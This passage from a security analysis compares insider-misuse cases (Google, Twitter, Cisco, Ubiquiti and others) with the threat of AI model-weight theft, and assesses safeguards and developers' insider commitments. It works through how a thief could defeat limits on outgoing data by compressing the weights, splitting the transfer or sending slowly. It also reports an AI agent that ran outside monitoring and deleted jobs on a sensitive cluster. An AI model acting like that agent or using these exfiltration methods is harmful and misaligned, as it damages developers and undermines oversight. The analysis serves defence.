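Closer monitoring also reduces staff privacy. Google records entire emergency sessions and uses software to look for malicious behaviour in the commands engineers type. Barrett and colleagues prefer teammates as reviewers of emergency access because they know the work well enough to spot a disguised action, but teammates may be friends. A central team is less likely to have such ties and can compare activity across the company, but it may not know why an engineer needed a particular file. Barrett and colleagues also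 advise companies to involve their legal and human resources departments to keep the monitoring within proper limits.

### The safeguards against the cases

The ratings below are judgements about what each safeguard would probably have done if the company had enforced it properly. "Stopped" means the person would have needed to deceive or recruit someone else to continue. "Limited" means the safeguard would have reduced the harm, and "recorded" means it would only have provided better evidence. A dash means the safeguard was irrelevant. Operator-free designs and confidential computing are not in the table because they would have a dash in every row.

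| Case | Role limits and removal of old access | Temporary access tied to a ticket | Second person's approval | Reviewed automation and rate limits | Customer log and approval | Delayed deletion and separate copies | Background check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Barksdale (press accounts) | – | Limited | Stopped | Stopped | Recorded | – | – |
| Facebook, 52 dismissals (a book's account) | Limited | Limited | Stopped | Limited | Limited | – | – |
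| Yahoo, Ruiz (convicted; method partly unknown) | – | Limited | Limited | Limited | – | – | – |
| Ring, viewing of at least 81 women (alleged) | Stopped | Stopped | Limited | Limited | Stopped | – | – |
| Twitter, Abouammo (convicted) | Limited | Limited | Limited | – | Recorded | – | – |
| Twitter, Alzabarah (charged) | Limited | Limited | Stopped | Limited | Recorded | – | – |
| Coinbase, support agents (alleged) | – | Limited | – | Limited | Limited | – | – |
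| Cisco, Ramesh (convicted) | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | – | Limited | – |
| Opexus, deletions (both brothers convicted) | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Limited | – | Limited | Stopped |
| Ubiquiti, Sharp (convicted) | – | Limited | Limited | Limited | – | Recorded | – |
| Capital One, Thompson (convicted; an outsider) | Stopped | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google, Ding (convicted of theft; appealing) | Limited | – | – | – | – | – | – |
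| OpenAI, Alfozan (charged; pleaded not guilty) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| ByteDance, Tian (alleged) | – | – | Limited | Limited | – | – | – |
| xAI, Grok's instructions (the company's account) | – | – | Stopped | Stopped | – | – | – |

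## How far do these cases carry over to AI model weights?

The cases are a good guide to why insiders misuse access and how long they go unnoticed, but a poor guide to how likely anyone is to steal model weights. Nobody has accused any of these insiders of taking weights. Both known leaks of weights, from Meta and Mistral, began with copies the developer had given to outsiders.

### How weights differ from the data in the cases

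Each record in a customer database is valuable on its own, so a Coinbase support agent who photographed a single account already had something to sell. Model weights are worth little until a thief has nearly all of them, but one copy is then enough for any number of people. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that such a copy is so valuable because it gives the thief the product of all the computing, data and research that went into training, and using it takes only the model's architecture and computers to run the model on. The architecture is the arrangement of the model's calculations, and the weights themselves may reveal it. RAND quotes an estimate of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, and puts the computing cost of generating about 750 words at less than half a cent.

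A developer can cut off someone who has only obtained a way to use its model, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had obtained an access key and were using its models outside their assigned work. It contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have shut off their use of the models.

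Deletion did serious damage at Cisco and Opexus, but it is a smaller threat to model weights. A developer that serves a finished model from many data centres has many copies of it, and a thief gains nothing by destroying one.

Researchers test and adjust model weights, and every group of servers that answers users' questions has to load a complete copy. But as RAND points out, most of this work does not require anyone to read the files freely. In this respect weights are easier to protect than customer records, because an engineer can question a model without seeing the numbers inside it, while a support agent has to see a customer's address to do the job. Developers can therefore have staff use the weights through software that passes on the model's answers but blocks copying of the files. The engineers who build and repair that software are harder to shut out. Developers also don't always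 restrict access this way; according to the talk *Security*, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops.

Know-how is much harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. These are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. Linwei Ding's notes on Google's supercomputers are know-how of this kind, as would be anything captured by the recorder that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly hid at OpenAI. The best-documented insider cases at AI developers are therefore better evidence about the theft of know-how than of weights.

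### How long a theft would take

Weights are also very large. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection, and about 93 days at one megabit per second.

| Storage per parameter | Size of the copy | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
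|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| ½ byte | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| ¼ byte | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |

This is the reason for limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit can be low because a language model's ordinary output is small. A server that writes 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second sends out roughly four kilobytes a second. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take about eight years. Models that produce images or video need a higher limit.

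In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists such limits first among its notable controls on weights, but claims only that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect. RAND calls for the limit to be built into hardware at its fourth security level. This matters for insiders because an administrator who can change software settings could raise a software limit.

The limit also has to apply to each machine separately. If a data centre has 1,000 such servers and limits only their combined output, a thief who could use the whole allowance would have the terabyte in about three days. Some channels also have to be fast, because a developer must deliver each new model to the data centres that will run it. An insider who can add a destination to that delivery doesn't need the slow route.

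Compression weakens the limit further. A thief who can run programs near the weights can round the numbers before sending them, as someone had done to the Mistral model that leaked in 2024. Rounding to half a byte per parameter cuts the transfer time from 93 days to 46, usually with some loss of quality. Sending that smaller copy through three machines at once would cut it to about 15 days.

A thief can also take the weights in pieces. A tenth of a model does not work, but the files of a released version stay the same, so the thief can copy the rest a month later or from a colleague's account. Ding copied documents for 346 days. Moving a terabyte over the same period would require about 270 kilobits per second, which might never trigger an alarm set for sudden bulk transfers. To detect this, a developer would have to add up what each person and machine has sent over many months.

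Some routes avoid the network limit. A technician could carry a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive. In distillation, someone trains another model on the first one's answers, so no weights leave the building. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic sets the threshold for a successful attack of this kind at roughly 10,000 transcripts, if they make the other model measurably better at high-risk tasks. Even if each transcript were 100 kilobytes, sending them all at one megabit per second would take only 2.2 hours. The imitation may be much weaker than the original, though.

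Limits on outgoing data mostly delay theft, and the delay is useful only if someone is looking. In the cases of reading and copying, the median time to discovery was between four and eight months. A victim that took that long to notice would lose a full terabyte of weights even if outgoing data were limited to one megabit per second.

### Who can reach the weights on rented computers?

Few AI developers own all the machines they use. Anthropic offers its main Claude models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so all three companies may hold copies of the same weights.

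Most of the developer's own staff can only use the model, but some write the software that loads the weights or administer the cloud accounts where the files are stored. These administrators are in much the same position as Nickolas Sharp was at Ubiquiti.

AI agents now work with employees' permissions too. According to ai.rud.is, an agent at Anthropic that was running outside the company's monitoring deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. The company now plans to use AI to search its records for worrying behaviour by insiders. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* counts both humans and AI systems as insiders.

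The host's engineers run the underlying layer, and its design determines how much they can see. An ordinary hypervisor does not shut them out, but AWS built its Nitro System to do so. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic warns that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven.

Data-centre technicians, guards and repair contractors can touch the machines but usually have no login. An encrypted disk is of little use to them, so a running server, which holds the weights in memory, is a better target. A developer that builds its own data centres still has this problem, because someone has to replace broken parts. In October 2026 Anthropic added data-centre physical security to its goals, saying that it matters more as the company builds up its own data centres.

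The number of people this amounts to is disputed. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argued that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order a team to extract Claude's weights from their own company's data centres. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage, so Habryka thought it was probably breaking its policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the same protections applied in every cloud. He later pointed out that Anthropic had already excluded "sophisticated insiders" from that promise.

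That answer works only if a host's staff count as insiders. Habryka thought most readers would take "insider" to mean Anthropic's own people, perhaps 50 to 100 of them, and that the wider reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that authorisation does not matter for someone with physical access to the machine. Karnofsky's reading is defensible under the US government's definition, which covers anyone with authorised access or knowledge. But a customer who reads that a company is protected against corporate spies would not guess that the promise excludes the data centre's owners.

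Karnofsky also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft. Habryka put the chance that any of the three would think it worth attempting within a year at about 6 per cent. The known cases don't help to check this guess, because none involves a theft ordered by the host's management.

### What standards and developers promise about insiders

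*Securing AI Model Weights* provides the usual scale for such promises. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND defined five security levels by the attacker a system could probably stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states' top-priority operations at level 5. Level 3 is the first to cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2. RAND groups disgruntled employees with criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. For level 3, it recommends reducing the number of people with access, requiring multi-party approval, and letting even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying.

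RAND's main example of an insider is a company employee. It separately covers suppliers that have access to information, under supply chain attacks, so a developer could meet the insider requirements and still have a security gap at its cloud host.

Later work has concentrated on level 5, the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level. A related task force includes data-centre operators as well as AI developers and has insider security as one of its four aims, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also lists sophisticated insiders among the threats to data centres that train advanced models. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme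 that would include work on personnel security. None of these plans and standards is binding on developers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to stating which attackers their security should stop, which must include insiders. The code lets each developer decide how capable an insider to plan for.

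Google DeepMind's framework, which uses RAND's scale, recommended in 2025 level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Level 2 does not cover insiders, so the framework recommended protection against them only for the second group. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, does not use RAND's levels. It calls for limiting staff to the access their jobs require, but does not distinguish insiders it covers from those it excludes.

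Anthropic has been the most explicit, and its exclusion is broad. Until May 2025 it left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, when it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under the stricter protections described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider, regardless of skill, as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Sharp would have met that definition at Ubiquiti, even though his own PayPal account helped to identify him. Only people with no approved way to reach the weights remain covered.

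Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason for the change. The company's main worry about weapons was that many people might use a model without its safeguards. It thought a trick that bypasses the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft, and judged that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not add much to the risk. This reasoning is sound for an employee who wants the model for personal use, but weaker for one who publishes the weights, because a single thief can then supply many users, as the leak of Meta's model showed.

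Despite the exclusion, Anthropic does have controls on these people. It requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and in 2024 it also planned to remove standing high-level access and plant fake weights as bait. But it doesn't claim that such measures would stop a determined insider with access. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says that no leading developer can yet make that claim. The published version of Anthropic's August 2026 report withholds caveats about six of the ten controls it lists, without identifying the six.

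Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, every developer go much further and show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The controls would apply to employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic presents this as a standard for the whole industry and will not commit to meeting it alone.

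### Do the lessons carry over?

The methods used to recruit insiders would need little change to target model weights. Ahmad Abouammo was cultivated slowly at Twitter, while Coinbase's support agents received mass offers, and neither approach depended on what the insider could access. The security company Intel 471 warns that a single insider at a cloud provider can expose many organisations at once. It has an interest in saying so because it sells intelligence about such threats, but the reasoning holds for a host that stores several developers' models.

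Leftover access would also put model weights at risk. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins* reports that companies rarely review the permissions their employees accumulate, which was apparently the problem Twitter had with Ali Alzabarah. A forgotten key is the most likely explanation for the deletions at Cisco, and someone with such a key could also copy a model from a storage account.

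Many of the cases also differ from the theft of model weights in motive or in the amount of data taken. Many of the insiders wanted information about particular people, such as a girlfriend, a colleague or a dissident, and would have had no interest in model weights. That rules out most of the cases at Google, Facebook, Yahoo and Ring as close parallels. Abouammo needed only a phone number. Ding's 14,000 pages, at a generous megabyte each, come to 14 gigabytes, about a seventieth of the size of the model in the example. Size alone would not protect the weights, though, since Reyes Daniel Ruiz estimated that he had collected two terabytes of private material over several years, twice the size of that model.

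It is also harder to profit from stolen weights. Someone who buys a customer's details can exploit them with little more than a telephone, while a buyer of weights needs expensive servers and a reason to prefer a stolen model to a free one. ai.rud.is argues that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, is about as capable as the model Anthropic offers only by invitation. If so, demand for stolen weights may be limited to states and competitors that want the best model, and to people who want one without safeguards.

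The largest gap concerns the hosts. Only the Opexus case clearly involves a host's staff attacking business customers' core data, and most of that attack consisted of deleting data in the hour after a dismissal. No engineer at one of the big clouds is known to have copied a customer's most valuable files. The hosts have strong reasons to prevent such a theft, because a single proven case could drive away other customers. But it would be among the hardest abuses to notice, and a host that discovered one would have strong reasons not to disclose it.

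The engineers' cases therefore apply better to model weights than the snooping or the bribed support agents do. Sharp had an administrator's rights and could rewrite the evidence, and Ding copied slowly with permissions he had for his job. An insider with either advantage would be a serious threat to weights, and probably a sophisticated one under Anthropic's definition. The small number of such cases is only mildly reassuring, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once. The criminals in the Coinbase case needed agents to keep photographing accounts for months, and they lost a source each time an agent was dismissed.
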